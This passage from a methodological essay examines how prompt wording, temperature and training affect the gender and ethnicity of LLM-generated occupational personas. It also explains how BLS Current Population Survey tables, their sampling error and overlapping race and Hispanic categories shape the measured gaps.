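The 15 points in the example are invented, but experiments have found shifts of this size. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested ten open models on 20 jobs that are mostly done by women and 20 mostly done by men, according to BLS data for 2021. They had ChatGPT help write 50 prompt templates. Half ask directly for a worker's gender in one word. The other half start an anecdote, such as one about recently meeting a plumber, and leave the model to continue with a pronoun. Chen and colleagues did not generate personas and count them. They read the probabilities of male, female and neutral words straight from the model, so their results contain no random error from drawing replies. Even so,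 the two kinds of template sometimes gave very different shares of women:

| Model | Jobs | Direct question | Anecdote | BLS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mostly men | 25.7% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mostly men | 0.5% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Mostly women | 86.9% | 64.0% | 89.2% |

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap changes sign, from −5 to +6 points. Other comparisons showed little difference. For example, the same model gave women 85.3% and 86.2% in the jobs mostly done by women. These figures are averages over 25 templates each, so some individual templates must differ by at least as much as the averages do. In early tests, Chen and colleagues also noticed that models associated active-voice sentences, such as "he gave me suggestions", with men, so they used many templates to average out such effects.

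In a smaller test, they put one of six instructions against gender bias before the prompt. Without an instruction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave men 73.3% in anecdotes about jobs mostly done by men. With an instruction, the figure ranged from 6.8% to 50.7%. Three of the instructions called for equal representation or equal probabilities, which accounts for some of that range, but the other three still produced figures between 30.3% and 50.7%.

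The measured gap between model output and official statistics also depends on the type of text requested. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, compared four small models with official statistics on gender by occupation. They used GPT-5.1 to write 100 versions of each request, so their results average over wordings. For US occupations, the average size of the gap for Qwen2.5-7B was 13 points when they asked for gender directly and 26 points when they asked for a story about a day in the worker's life. For the smallest Llama model, the gap fell from about 31 points with the direct request to 20 with the story. Another AI model classified the characters in the stories, so misclassification may explain part of the difference.

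Changing one word in a prompt can change how often a model's characters are masculine. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models complete 23,800 short stories about talking animals. They varied the animal, the temperature and the place the animal was going to, with 50 stories for each combination. Characters were masculine in 31.6% of the stories set at a river and 45.8% of those set in a store. Each percentage is based on 5,950 stories, so its standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, ignoring clustering. The effect of the setting is as large as many of the gaps that persona audits report, although Finkley and colleagues do not consider it major, and it is not major compared with the differences between models.

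Some findings do hold when the prompt is reworded. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), models simulated the survey answers of people with two identity features, and the answers mostly reflected only one of them. The result was similar whether the model estimated the answers of 1,000 people at once, played one person at a time or only supplied probabilities. By the study's measure, one feature dominated in 75% to 83% of cases for every combination of model and method. An auditor can show that a finding is this robust only by trying several wordings.

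The evidence on temperature is mixed. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* tested four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and found that each increase of one standard deviation, about 0.29, multiplied the odds of a female persona by 0.71. Over the whole range, that would reduce a share of 80% women to about 61%. In the same study, mentioning a university degree in the prompt doubled the odds of a female persona, which is enough to raise a share of 60% to 75%. Finkley and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of temperature, perhaps because they stayed closer to the default settings. Temperature also has less effect when one option already has nearly all the probability. In the two-token calculation, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 reduces a share of 80% to 75%, but a share of 99.9% only to 99.6%.

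Studies of simulated survey answers also disagree about the effect of temperature. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), average answers differed by at most about 0.02 across three temperatures, on a scale from 1 to 4. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that at low temperatures nearly all the answers to some questions were identical, while higher temperatures produced more variety but also more invalid answers. It concluded that no temperature is the natural choice.

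### Modal and distributional generation

Two models can have the same gap for different reasons. Van der Linden and colleagues call generation modal when a model gives nearly every persona in an occupation the same attribute, and distributional when it spreads personas over several groups. They found that gender generation was mostly modal in the models they audited.

They measure this in two ways. The top share is the proportion of personas in the most common group. Shannon entropy, the measure of coverage introduced above, is lower the more the personas are concentrated in one group, and its maximum rises from 1 for two groups to 2 for four. The auditor compares the model's entropy with that of the real workforce in the same occupation. For the pharmacists, the possibilities include

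| | Women | Top share | Entropy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official table | 60% | 60% | 0.97 | – |
| Original personas | 80% | 80% | 0.72 | +20 |
| Only women | 100% | 100% | 0 | +40 |
| Only men | 0% | 100% | 0 | −60 |

Neither measure shows which group is the common one, so an auditor needs them in addition to the gap.

If a model gives every persona in an occupation the same gender, the gap between its percentage of women and the reference percentage depends mainly on the reference. A model that makes every nurse and every pharmacist a woman has a gap of +40 points for pharmacists but only +9 for nurses, because 91.3% of nurses were women in the data that Chen and colleagues used. Averaging across occupations can also hide errors, because positive and negative gaps cancel. If 60% of workers are women in each of ten occupations, a model that produces only women in six of them and only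 men in the other four has an average gap of zero, though it is off by 40 points in the six and 60 points in the four.

Some training methods encourage modal generation. Jiang and colleagues trained four models to produce an even split between women and men, using direct preference optimization, a common method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Afterwards, every model gave all the personas in an occupation the same gender. Jiang and colleagues explain that the method pushes a model towards a single best reply. The prompt may contribute too, since a request for "a profile" of a pharmacist could reasonably mean a typical one. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest testing whether asking for "a random engineer" produces more variety than asking for "a typical engineer".

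Post-stratification, which weights each group to match its share of the reference population, cannot correct a set of personas, or of survey respondents, in which a group never appears. If the set has 1,000 female pharmacists and no men, the weight for men is their reference share, 0.40, divided by 0. With two men in the set, each man would get a weight of about 200 and each woman about 0.6. The weighted share of men would then be right, but two personas would supply 40% of the weight in any later analysis of, say, salaries or motivations. The effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², would be about 12, although the set contains 1,002 personas.

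Some demographic groups can be missing entirely from generated personas. Amidei and colleagues raised neuroticism to its maximum in five runs, and GPT-4o produced 4,130 personas, none of them Black. The true rate of Black personas under those prompts could be slightly above zero, but it is probably below 1 in 1,400. Finkley and colleagues got 4,200 animal stories from Mistral's model, of which nine had a feminine character, a cat in each case.

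The auditor can fill an empty group by asking for "a male pharmacist", but those personas come from a different prompt and so from a different output distribution. The set then has the right share of men because the auditor fixed that share, as in a quota sample. Putting the target shares in the prompt does not reliably work either. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the average gap for US occupations grew from 13 to 23 points for two of the four models and hardly changed for the others.

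### The personas that users receive

Repeated requests are still an excellent way to study a model's output distribution, which is a real property of the model. The draws are random and there is no nonresponse, so few surveys of people come as close to textbook random sampling. With an open model, a researcher can even compute the probability of each reply. "Given this prompt, this model makes 80% of pharmacists women" is a precise claim with a valid confidence interval. For a company whose product always sends the same prompt, that may be the claim that matters, and the standard error from that one wording is the right one until the model changes.

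The objection can go further, because many users together do receive a population of personas. Suppose that people request two million pharmacist personas in a year. An auditor with access to the providers' logs could draw 1,000 at random, and every persona in the logs would have a known inclusion probability. Strata, weights and even Meng's formula would then apply to this population of personas. The auditor could say how well the 1,000 represent the two million, but comparing the personas with working pharmacists would still be a comparison between two populations.

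Without the logs, the auditor has to know what people ask for. The share of women among the personas they receive is

Σ wₜ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of women that request t produces and wₜ is the proportion of all personas that come from such requests. Chen and colleagues use an average of this form with equal weights for their templates, which makes sense for comparing jobs but says nothing about actual use. The weights can decide the result, as in this invented example:

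| Kind of request | Women | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Story | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Profiles with equal numbers of women and men | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| All personas | | 68% | 56% |

Compared with the official 60%, the gap is +8 with the first mix and −4 with the second, though the model is the same.

To be realistic, the mix would have to cover languages, model versions, temperatures, earlier messages in the conversation and the hidden instructions that companies add to their products. It would also have to reflect who is asking. *It's How You Ask* (2026) took real workplace prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and reworded them with features more common in women's writing. The replies changed in length, complexity and formality, and these features had more influence than explicit signs of gender such as names.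 The study did not measure the demographics of personas, but if those also depend on the style of the prompt, the mix of users affects the share of women among the personas. WildChat contains only conversations that people agreed to share, so an auditor who took the weights from it would have a self-selected sample of prompts.

The auditor would also have to decide whether to count personas, users or readers. A firm that sends one prompt 100,000 times generates 100,000 personas but is one user. Most of those personas may go unread, while thousands of people may read a single persona in a popular textbook.

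## How the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures who works in each occupation

The official share in a persona audit is also an estimate, but it comes from a probability sample of real people. BLS's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* is the first in a set of yearly tables that includes Table 11, which most US audits use. In Table 11 for 2025, women make up 62.7% of 365,000 pharmacists, close to the 60% in the invented examples above. A typical month's sample includes only about 100 pharmacists.

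### From an interview to a printed percentage

The Census Bureau conducts the Current Population Survey (CPS) for BLS. Interviewers try to reach about 60,000 households each month, according to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*. A household takes part for four months, leaves the survey for eight and returns for another four. Interviewers usually conduct the first interview in person, prefer to do the fifth in person too, and mostly telephone in between. They ask about work during one week, generally the one that includes the 12th of the month.

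One person can answer for the whole household. BLS's *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) lists this as a possible source of error, because people may not know enough about each other's work. For example, a woman might report that her brother works in a hospital pharmacy. He could be a pharmacist or a pharmacy technician. Table 11 lists technicians separately, and a higher share of them are women (76.8%) than of pharmacists.

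The interviewer records the job title and main duties, and coders at the Census Bureau match this description to one of several hundred occupations. Jobs that fit none of the specific titles go into catch-all rows such as "Managers, all other", which has 5.5 million people, more than the row for elementary and middle school teachers. An auditor matching the job title in a prompt to a row of the table may also find that no specific row fits.

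Each person in the sample then receives a weight, which is the number of people they represent. If one month's sample includes 104 pharmacists, 65 of them women, and each has a weight of 3,500, the estimate is 364,000 pharmacists, of whom 62.5% are women. In practice the weights vary. The Census Bureau adjusts them for households that did not respond, then makes them add up to population controls, which are outside estimates of the number of people by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. BLS averages the monthly results over the year and publishes the number of workers in thousands, followed by the percentages.

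Table 11 covers employed civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. BLS counts people with several jobs only once, in the job where they worked the most hours. It includes foreign citizens living temporarily in the United States, unless they live on embassy premises, and leaves out people whose only work was volunteering or looking after their own home. It also includes the self-employed, who numbered about 9.8 million in 2025, not counting those who had incorporated their businesses. The table therefore excludes pharmacists who are retired, serving in the army or unemployed, although a typical prompt for a pharmacist persona doesn't rule them out.

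The table also gives each attribute separately, so an auditor can look up the share of women and the share of Black workers among pharmacists, but not the share of Black women. A companion table gives ages by occupation, with a median of 42.3 years for registered nurses and 26.1 for cashiers.

### Falling response rates

The CPS has the same number of eligible households as in 1981, although the population it covers has grown by 61%, according to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). The response rate fell from 87% in October 2015 to 69% in September 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Statistics* (2026). It was 64% in November 2025, which Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* describes as the lowest in recent history. In April 2026, BLS put the rate in the upper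 60s. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago.

Fewer replies make the table less precise, but they distort an occupation's share of women only if women and men in it respond at different rates. For example, if 70% of female pharmacists and 63% of male pharmacists responded, women would be 65.1% of the pharmacists in the sample instead of 62.7%. The population controls would not correct a difference that occurs only among pharmacists, because they fix the number of women in the population but not in each occupation.

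The studies that GAO reviewed found little nonresponse bias in the main results, such as the unemployment rate. But none examined the period after 2021, and an accurate unemployment rate is only weak evidence that the shares within each occupation are accurate. Census staff expected to release an analysis of 2020 to 2024 in May 2026. At the end of October 2026, the newest study on BLS's list of such analyses was from January 2024.

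### Confidence intervals for large and small occupations

Table 11 prints no margins of error, so an auditor has to calculate them. The formula in BLS's guide for the standard error of a yearly percentage is

standard error = f × √((α + βy)/y × p(100 − p))

Here p is the percentage and y is the number of people it is a percentage of, such as all pharmacists. BLS publishes a spreadsheet with values of α and β for different kinds of estimate, and a factor f that converts a monthly error into a yearly one. BLS last updated it in October 2023, so it does not reflect the most recent fall in survey response.

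A rough version is enough to show the size of the errors. If the CPS were a simple random sample, the term α + βy would be about 3,500, the number of people each respondent stands for. The factor f depends on how often the same people appear. If everyone keeps the same occupation, the rotation of households makes the 11 months of 2025 worth about 3.1 independent monthly samples, so f is 1/√3.1, or 0.57. The same reasoning gives 0.88 for a quarterly average, and BLS's own quarterly factor for the number of Black people in work is 0.86. For biological scientists,

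standard error = 0.57 × √(3,500/100,000 × 47.8 × 52.2) ≈ 5.3 percentage points

The table compares them with two larger occupations:

| | Biological scientists | Pharmacists | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed in 2025 | 100,000 | 365,000 | 2,254,000 |
| People in one month's sample | 29 | 104 | 644 |
| Women | 47.8% | 62.7% | 20.3% |
| Standard error | 5.3 points | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |
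| 95% confidence interval | 37% to 58% | 57% to 68% | 18.5% to 22.1% |

The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because the weights are unequal and the Census Bureau samples households in clusters. The official figures cannot show whether most biological scientists are women or men.

This uncertainty carries over to the gap. If 80% of 1,000 invented pharmacists are women, the gap from the real table is +17.3 points. The standard error is 1.3 points for the personas and 2.7 for the table, which combine to

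√(1.3² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.0 points

The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about 11 to 23 points. Using 10,000 personas would narrow it only to about 12 to 23, because most of the uncertainty comes from the table. For an occupation as small as biological scientists, random error in the official figure alone could produce a gap of less than 10 points.

A comparison with the 2020 edition, BLS's *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, shows how much more the figures for small occupations move:

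| Occupation | Employed in 2025 | Women, 2020 | Women, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 3,511,000 | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| Software developers | 2,254,000 | 19.4% | 20.3% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,766,000 | 59.7% | 59.1% |
| Lawyers | 1,146,000 | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| Software testers | 72,000 | 25.1% | 50.6% |
| Statisticians | 50,000 | 50.3% | 32.8% |

The rise for lawyers is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The fall for statisticians is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The share for software testers doubled, a change of about three standard errors. That is hard to attribute to chance, but anyone who searches hundreds of rows for large changes will find a few extreme ones. If an auditor compared the same personas with both tables, the gap for software testers would change by 25 points. Averaging several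 years of the table would give a steadier reference for small occupations if the true share had not changed much.

### Shares that BLS withholds

In Table 11, BLS prints a dash instead of percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. The 2025 table therefore gives the number of actors, economists, legislators and optometrists, but not their demographic shares. An occupation with 50,000 workers has about 14 people in a month's sample. If half of them are women, the 95% interval for the yearly share extends about 15 percentage points in each direction. BLS's 2018 guide sets a lower general minimum of 35,000 workers for yearly percentages.

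The rule depends on the size of the occupation, not the size of the group within it. In the table, Black workers are 3.5% of biological scientists. A year's data carry about as much information as 89 independent interviews with biological scientists, and 3.5% of 89 is about three people. A persona set with no Black biological scientists would have a gap of −3.5 points, but the official share is too uncertain for a firm conclusion about a difference that small.

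In the table, women make up 0.0% of 121,000 brickmasons and related workers and 100.0% of 113,000 skincare specialists. These figures come from a sample, and the country certainly has some female brickmasons. The sample is small enough that BLS could easily have found none even if women were 2% of the occupation. An auditor who divides the share of women among the personas by the official share, instead of subtracting, cannot calculate a result for brickmasons because the official share is zero.

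### The missing October and the new population controls

The Census Bureau did not conduct interviews in October 2025 because the federal government was shut down. The 2025 figures are therefore averages of 11 months, and BLS warns that they are "not strictly comparable" with those for other years. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) describes how the cancelled survey also interrupted statistics that the Atlanta Federal Reserve derives from the CPS, and examines whether the shutdown affected response rates afterwards.

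The missing October data probably changed few occupational shares by much. If October's share had differed from the average of the other months by 6 points, including it would have changed the yearly figure by only half a point. Seasonal work is the most likely exception. Many farm workers are employed only at harvest, so the ethnic mix of farm work in October may differ from the yearly average. The loss of precision is also small, because every household due for an interview in October was due for at least one other in 2025.

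New population controls are a bigger obstacle to comparing 2025 with earlier years. According to BLS's *Technical Documentation*, the Census Bureau calculates these population estimates by taking the latest ten-yearly census, adding births, subtracting deaths and adjusting for estimated migration. It updates them every year, and BLS introduces them with the January figures. The estimated civilian population aged 16 and over rose by 5.1 million between 2024 and 2025, compared with 1.6 million the year before. Part of the 2025 increase came from better estimates of people already in the country.

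New controls can change the measured make-up of an occupation even if nobody changes jobs. In BLS's yearly figures, the number of Asian workers rose by 8.6% between 2024 and 2025, while total employment rose by 1.3%. The Asian share of computer and mathematical occupations rose from 23.3% to 25.2%. It would have reached 24.7% if the number of Asian workers had grown by 8.6% in every occupation and the number of other workers had grown at its own overall rate. Nobody can tell from the yearly figures alone how much of the 8.6% came from the new controls and how much from people finding work. For the same personas, an auditor who used the 2024 table and one who used the 2025 table would report gaps in the Asian share of these occupations that differ by almost two percentage points.

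The same problem affects comparisons with 2026. BLS's *Employment Situation* (2026), the jobs report for February, includes tables on that year's population adjustments. Average employment was 163.0 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 163.7 million a year earlier, according to BLS's *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*. The adjustments may account for some of that difference. BLS normally publishes the yearly tables early in the following year, so the 2025 edition of Table 11 is still the latest in December 2026.

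### Immigrants and informal workers

Migration is the hardest part of the controls to estimate, because no register records everyone who arrives or leaves. GAO cites three studies and a BLS analysis that found that out-of-date population information had made the household survey understate population and employment. These findings concern national totals and do not show how many workers the survey missed in each occupation.

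The survey could also get the national totals right but undercount immigrants in particular jobs. If recently arrived Hispanic roofers responded less often than US-born Hispanic office workers, the weights would restore the correct total number of Hispanic people by counting the office workers more heavily. The Hispanic share would then be too low among roofers and too high among office workers.

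An error of this kind matters most in occupations that employ many immigrants. The following calculation assumes, for illustration, that the true number of Hispanic workers in each occupation is 10% or 30% higher than the published one:

| Occupation | Published Hispanic share | With 10% more | With 30% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drywall and ceiling tile installers | 68.5% | 70.5% | 73.9% |
| Construction labourers | 55.2% | 57.5% | 61.6% |
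| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 49.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| Pharmacists | 6.1% | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Correcting for even a large undercount would change the Hispanic share of pharmacists by less than two points, but it could add six points to the Hispanic share of construction labourers or cleaners. Correcting for an undercount of Asian workers would similarly affect their share of manicurists and pedicurists, which is 67.5% in the table. Gender shares would change less in jobs that one gender dominates. If all the missing Hispanic construction labourers were men, the 30% scenario would reduce the share of women from 4.7% to 4.0%.

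The CPS can include informal workers whom no employer reports, such as a nanny paid in cash, because interviewers ask households rather than firms. But respondents may not mention such work, and GAO lists alternative work arrangements as difficult to measure. The table also leaves many people out of an occupation they work in because it counts them only in their main job. A teacher who drives a taxi at weekends, for example, counts only as a teacher. The undercount is probably largest for drivers, couriers, cleaners and childcare workers. It would distort the demographic shares only if the people left out differed from those counted, which can't be determined from the published figures.

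### The dispute over BLS

On August 1, 2025, President Donald Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. That morning's jobs report had lowered the earlier estimates of job growth for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump accused the agency of rigging the figures and offered no evidence.

The monthly jobs report combines two surveys, and the revisions came from the employer survey, which BLS uses to count jobs on company payrolls by industry. Many employers answer late, so BLS publishes a first estimate and revises it twice as more replies arrive. It later corrects the results with unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of employment. According to GAO, BLS first reported 187,000 new jobs for July 2023, then revised the number to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000.

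Some later corrections were large. In February 2026, BLS reduced its estimate of total payroll employment in March 2025 by 0.5%. The first estimates can be quite inaccurate, but the revisions are not evidence of manipulation. GAO found that BLS had met its accuracy goals from 2020 to 2025, although it had loosened one of them during the pandemic. All 14 outside experts GAO interviewed agreed that BLS used accepted statistical methods, and 12 considered the report accurate enough for economic policy and business decisions.

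The payroll revisions do not change the figures in Table 11, which come from the household survey. An error in the number of jobs at employers would not change the percentage of pharmacists who are women, so the revisions are not a reason to reject a persona audit that uses Table 11. If political pressure influenced how BLS ran its surveys in general, Table 11 could be affected too, but the accusations of 2025 provide no evidence that this has happened.

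Weaker outside scrutiny and a lack of money are more direct risks to the table. In 2025 the Departments of Labor and Commerce abolished three outside advisory committees that had given BLS feedback. In April 2025, before the dismissal, BLS relaxed its precision requirement for the household survey because falling response rates made the old one difficult to meet. The survey now has to be precise enough for a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate to be statistically significant, instead of 0.2.

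BLS and the Census Bureau hope to reach more people by letting them answer online. In its report to Congress, BLS proposed to try this first in a separate survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months. The whole plan would cost about $60 million a year. The trial matters because people may answer differently online than to an interviewer. This could affect the occupation data if people describe their jobs differently when nobody asks follow-up questions. GAO reports that a lack of funds may delay the full introduction of online answers, which the agencies had planned for 2027.

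### Other official sources

Auditors who find Table 11 too imprecise have three main alternatives, but only the American Community Survey offers similar demographic detail by occupation:

| Source | Workers covered | Occupations | Demographic detail | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, Table 11 | Employed civilians aged 16 and over, by main job | Several hundred | Sex, race, Hispanic origin | 60,000 households a month |
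| American Community Survey | Employed civilians aged 16 and over | Broader groups in the standard tables, more detail in individual records | Sex, race, Hispanic origin and many others | About 3.5 million addresses a year |
| BLS employer wage survey | Employees, but not the self-employed | About 830 | None | About 1.1 million workplaces over three years |
| Employer diversity reports | Staff of private employers with at least 100 workers | Ten broad categories | Sex, race, Hispanic origin | All such employers, not a sample |

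The Census Bureau completes American Community Survey interviews at around two million homes a year, while the CPS reaches perhaps 140,000 different households. For a small occupation such as biological scientists, the larger survey should reduce the margin of error from about 10 points to about 3. Its margins are still wide in tables that cover few people. ArcticStat's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026), a copy of one of the survey's tables for 2024, includes an estimate of 1,643 registered nurses, plus or minus 624.

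Table 11 covers all employed civilians, while Census Reporter's similar *Table B24020* covers only people who work full-time all year. Women are more likely than men to work part-time, so B24020 will usually show a lower share of women. B24020 also merges many occupations, putting software developers in the same row as programmers, software testers, web developers and web designers. In Table 11, women are 20.3% of software developers and 57.0% of web designers. Combining all five occupations gives 22.1%, which is a reasonable reference for developers but 35 points too low for web designers. B24020 has no separate row for pharmacists, so an auditor would have to calculate their share of women from the individual records that the Census Bureau releases.

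BLS uses its employer wage survey to estimate how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. The estimates are more detailed than Table 11, but BLS does not ask employers about workers' gender or race. The survey can help an auditor check the salaries in the personas or decide how much weight to give each occupation in an average.

Large private employers report the make-up of their staff to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on the EEO-1 form. These reports have no sampling error, since every employer above the size limit must file one. But they group pharmacists, lawyers and software developers together as "Professionals", and they leave out the self-employed and the staff of small firms. They suit an audit of personas described as professionals at large companies better than an audit of any single occupation.

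## How race and ethnicity categories can create a false gap

An accurate table can still mislead an auditor if its groups differ from those used for the personas. This happens with race in Table 11. The CPS asks about Hispanic ethnicity and race separately, so a housekeeper with Mexican parents might answer that she is both Hispanic and White. Most BLS publications count such a person in both the White and the Hispanic figures, as BLS's *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity* explains. They also count Hispanic people who are Black or Asian in both groups.

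BLS puts people who report two or more races in a separate category, not in the White, Black or Asian groups. Table 11 has no column for them, or for American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders, so its three racial columns add up to a little less than 100%. Adding the Hispanic column usually takes the total well above 100%. In the 2025 table, maids and housekeeping cleaners are 74.7% White, 15.0% Black, 5.4% Asian and 49.8% Hispanic, a total of 144.9%.

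Language models mostly give each persona one ethnicity label. In their audit of 41 occupations, van der Linden and colleagues asked for ethnicity in a single field that allowed several entries, but fewer than 1% of the personas received more than one. A model that invents a housekeeper with Mexican parents will probably enter only "Hispanic". She then counts only towards the Hispanic share of the personas, whereas a real woman like her counts towards both the Hispanic and the White shares of the workforce. This makes White workers appear underrepresented among the personas.

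### The size of the false gap

Suppose that a model invents a set of housekeepers who match the real ones in every respect, but labels each Hispanic persona only "Hispanic". Let W be the percentage of real housekeepers who are White, H the percentage who are Hispanic, and x the percentage who are both. Then

White share of the personas = W − x

gap = (W − x) − W = −x

The set has exactly the right people in it, so the whole gap is false. Table 11 does not give x, but W and H limit it:

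max(0, W + H − 100) ≤ x ≤ min(W, H)

If the two percentages add up to more than 100, the excess must come from people who belong to both groups. The overlap also cannot be larger than the smaller group. So between 24.5% and 49.8% of housekeepers must be both White and Hispanic.

That range is too wide to correct an audit with, but BLS also publishes the racial make-up of Hispanic workers as a whole. In the 2023 labour force, according to a BLS report on race and ethnicity, 89% of Hispanic people were White, 5% were Black and 1% were Asian. BLS (2020) gave the same three percentages for 2019, so they seem to be stable. Multiplying the Hispanic share of an occupation by 0.89 gives an estimate of x:

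| Occupation, 2025 | White | Hispanic | Possible false gap | Estimated false gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction labourers | 86.4% | 55.2% | −41.6 to −55.2 | −49 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 74.7% | 49.8% | −24.5 to −49.8 | −44 |
| Cooks | 71.4% | 39.2% | −10.6 to −39.2 | −35 |
| Aircraft pilots and flight engineers | 91.7% | 6.9% | 0 to −6.9 | −6 |

The other columns support the estimate for housekeepers. The overlap could be as small as 24.5% only if every Black and Asian housekeeper were Hispanic. If none of them were, any Hispanic housekeepers who are not White would be among the 4.9% who fall outside all three racial columns. The overlap would then be at least 44.9%, close to the estimate of 44.3%.

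The national figure fits some occupations badly. Among drywall and ceiling tile installers, 68.5% are Hispanic and 17.2% fall outside the three racial columns. Many of the 17.2% are probably Hispanic workers who chose another race or more than one. If all of them are Hispanic, at most 75% of Hispanic installers are White. The occupation is small, so chance may explain part of the difference, but an auditor who corrects a single occupation should give the range as well as the estimate.

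The false gap can also fall on the Hispanic share. If a model labels some White Hispanic personas "White" and the rest "Hispanic", the first group is missing from the Hispanic count and the second from the White count. The two false gaps still add up to −x. With one label per persona, the overlap can make a group look too small, but it cannot explain why a group looks too large.

### Recalculating the audit's results

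Van der Linden and colleagues found average gaps of −31 points for White workers, −9 for Black, +17 for Hispanic and +12 for Asian across the 41 occupations and four models. They compared personas that nearly all had one label with BLS shares for overlapping categories, so part of the −31-point gap for White workers is false.

The four gaps themselves help to show how much. They add up to −11. If nearly every persona had exactly one of the four labels, the persona shares add up to about 100, so the BLS shares must add up to about 111. In 2023, the year of the audit's reference data, White, Black and Asian people together made up about 97% of all employed people. If the same was true of the 41 occupations, the average Hispanic share in them was about 14%. The false gap is then

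0.89 × 14 ≈ 12 points

and the corrected White gap is about −19. Rounding in the published figures could move this by a few points. If the average Hispanic share were instead 19%, as it was among all workers in 2023, the false gap would be 17 points and the corrected one −14. Van der Linden and colleagues have released their personas and scripts, so anyone can replace this estimate with an exact calculation.

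White workers therefore remain under-represented, but by perhaps half to two-thirds of the published amount. The error is largest in the occupations with the most Hispanic workers, so the audit's regression of White personas on the White share of each occupation also needs recalculating. In some occupations the overlap hardly matters. Among Mistral's biologists, for example, the share of White personas was 84 percentage points too low and the share of Asian personas was 87 points too high, so "Asian" had replaced "White".

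The correction barely changes the shortage of Black personas. Only about 5% of Hispanic workers are Black, so at an average Hispanic share of 14% the correction is less than one point, and the gap moves from −9 to about −8. The excess of Hispanic personas also remains, because using a single label cannot create an excess. For housekeepers, the Hispanic gap was about +48 points in all four models. Since 52% of real housekeepers were Hispanic in 2023, nearly all the AI-generated housekeepers must have been Hispanic.

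What such a set implies about White housekeepers depends on the categories. The following comparison uses the 2025 table and supposes that every persona is Hispanic:

| How the auditor counts White housekeepers | Personas | Workforce | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per persona, Table 11 as published | 0% | 74.7% | −74.7 |
| White and not Hispanic, on both sides | 0% | about 30% | about −30 |
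| White including Hispanic, on both sides, if 89% of the personas are also White | 89% | 74.7% | +14 |

The first row compares unlike groups. The other two rows are valid comparisons, although their gaps have opposite signs. A set made up only of Hispanic housekeepers has too few non-Hispanic White people, and could also have too many White people by the CPS definition.

### The missing mixed-race cooks

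The same overlap affects another of the audit's results. In their main text, van der Linden and colleagues write that BLS data imply roughly 33% of cooks hold "multi-race identifiers", compared with almost none of the invented cooks. They call this a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity, and put the shortfall across occupations at 10 to 40 percentage points.

Their Appendix C gives the formula behind the 33%. They add up the White, Black, Asian and Hispanic shares, subtract 100, and treat any excess as the share of workers with more than one label. The 2025 figures for cooks give much the same result:

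71.4 + 17.3 + 5.6 + 39.2 − 100 = 33.5%

The appendix acknowledges that the excess comes largely from Hispanic workers who also report a race. It says "multi-race" should be read in that sense, and that the gap mostly reflects missing combinations of Hispanic and a race rather than of two races, such as Black and White.

BLS's rules support a stronger conclusion. Since people of two or more races are outside the White, Black and Asian columns, those three columns never overlap with one another. If O is the percentage of workers outside all three, the columns add up to 100 − O, and the formula reduces to

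(100 − O) + H − 100 = H − O

For cooks, that is 39.2 − 5.7 = 33.5. The formula subtracts people of two or more races because they are part of O, so the supposed multi-race share would go down if more cooks were both Black and White.

A better reference for mixed-race personas is the BLS category Two or More Races, which made up 2% of the labour force in 2023. A set with fewer than 1% mixed-race personas falls one or two percentage points short of that figure. This shortfall is a large share of a small group, but it does not support a claim that a third of cooks are missing an identity. The models do, however, seldom describe anyone as both Hispanic and a member of a race, even when the prompt allows it.

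### Making the categories match

The most reliable correction uses individual survey records instead of the published table. Both the CPS and the American Community Survey release anonymised records that include each person's occupation, race, Hispanic ethnicity and weight. The auditor first puts every Hispanic worker in one group, whatever their race. The remaining workers then go into groups for White, Black, Asian, any other single race, and two or more races. Each worker is now in exactly one group, and for a given occupation

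share of group g = sum of weights in group g / sum of all weights

These shares add up to 100%, as those of single-label personas do. An auditor who has only Table 11 can approximate them with the national percentages:

| | White, not Hispanic | Black, not Hispanic | Asian, not Hispanic | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeepers | 30.4% | 12.5% | 4.9% | 49.8% | 2.4% |
| Cooks | 36.5% | 15.3% | 5.2% | 39.2% | 3.8% |

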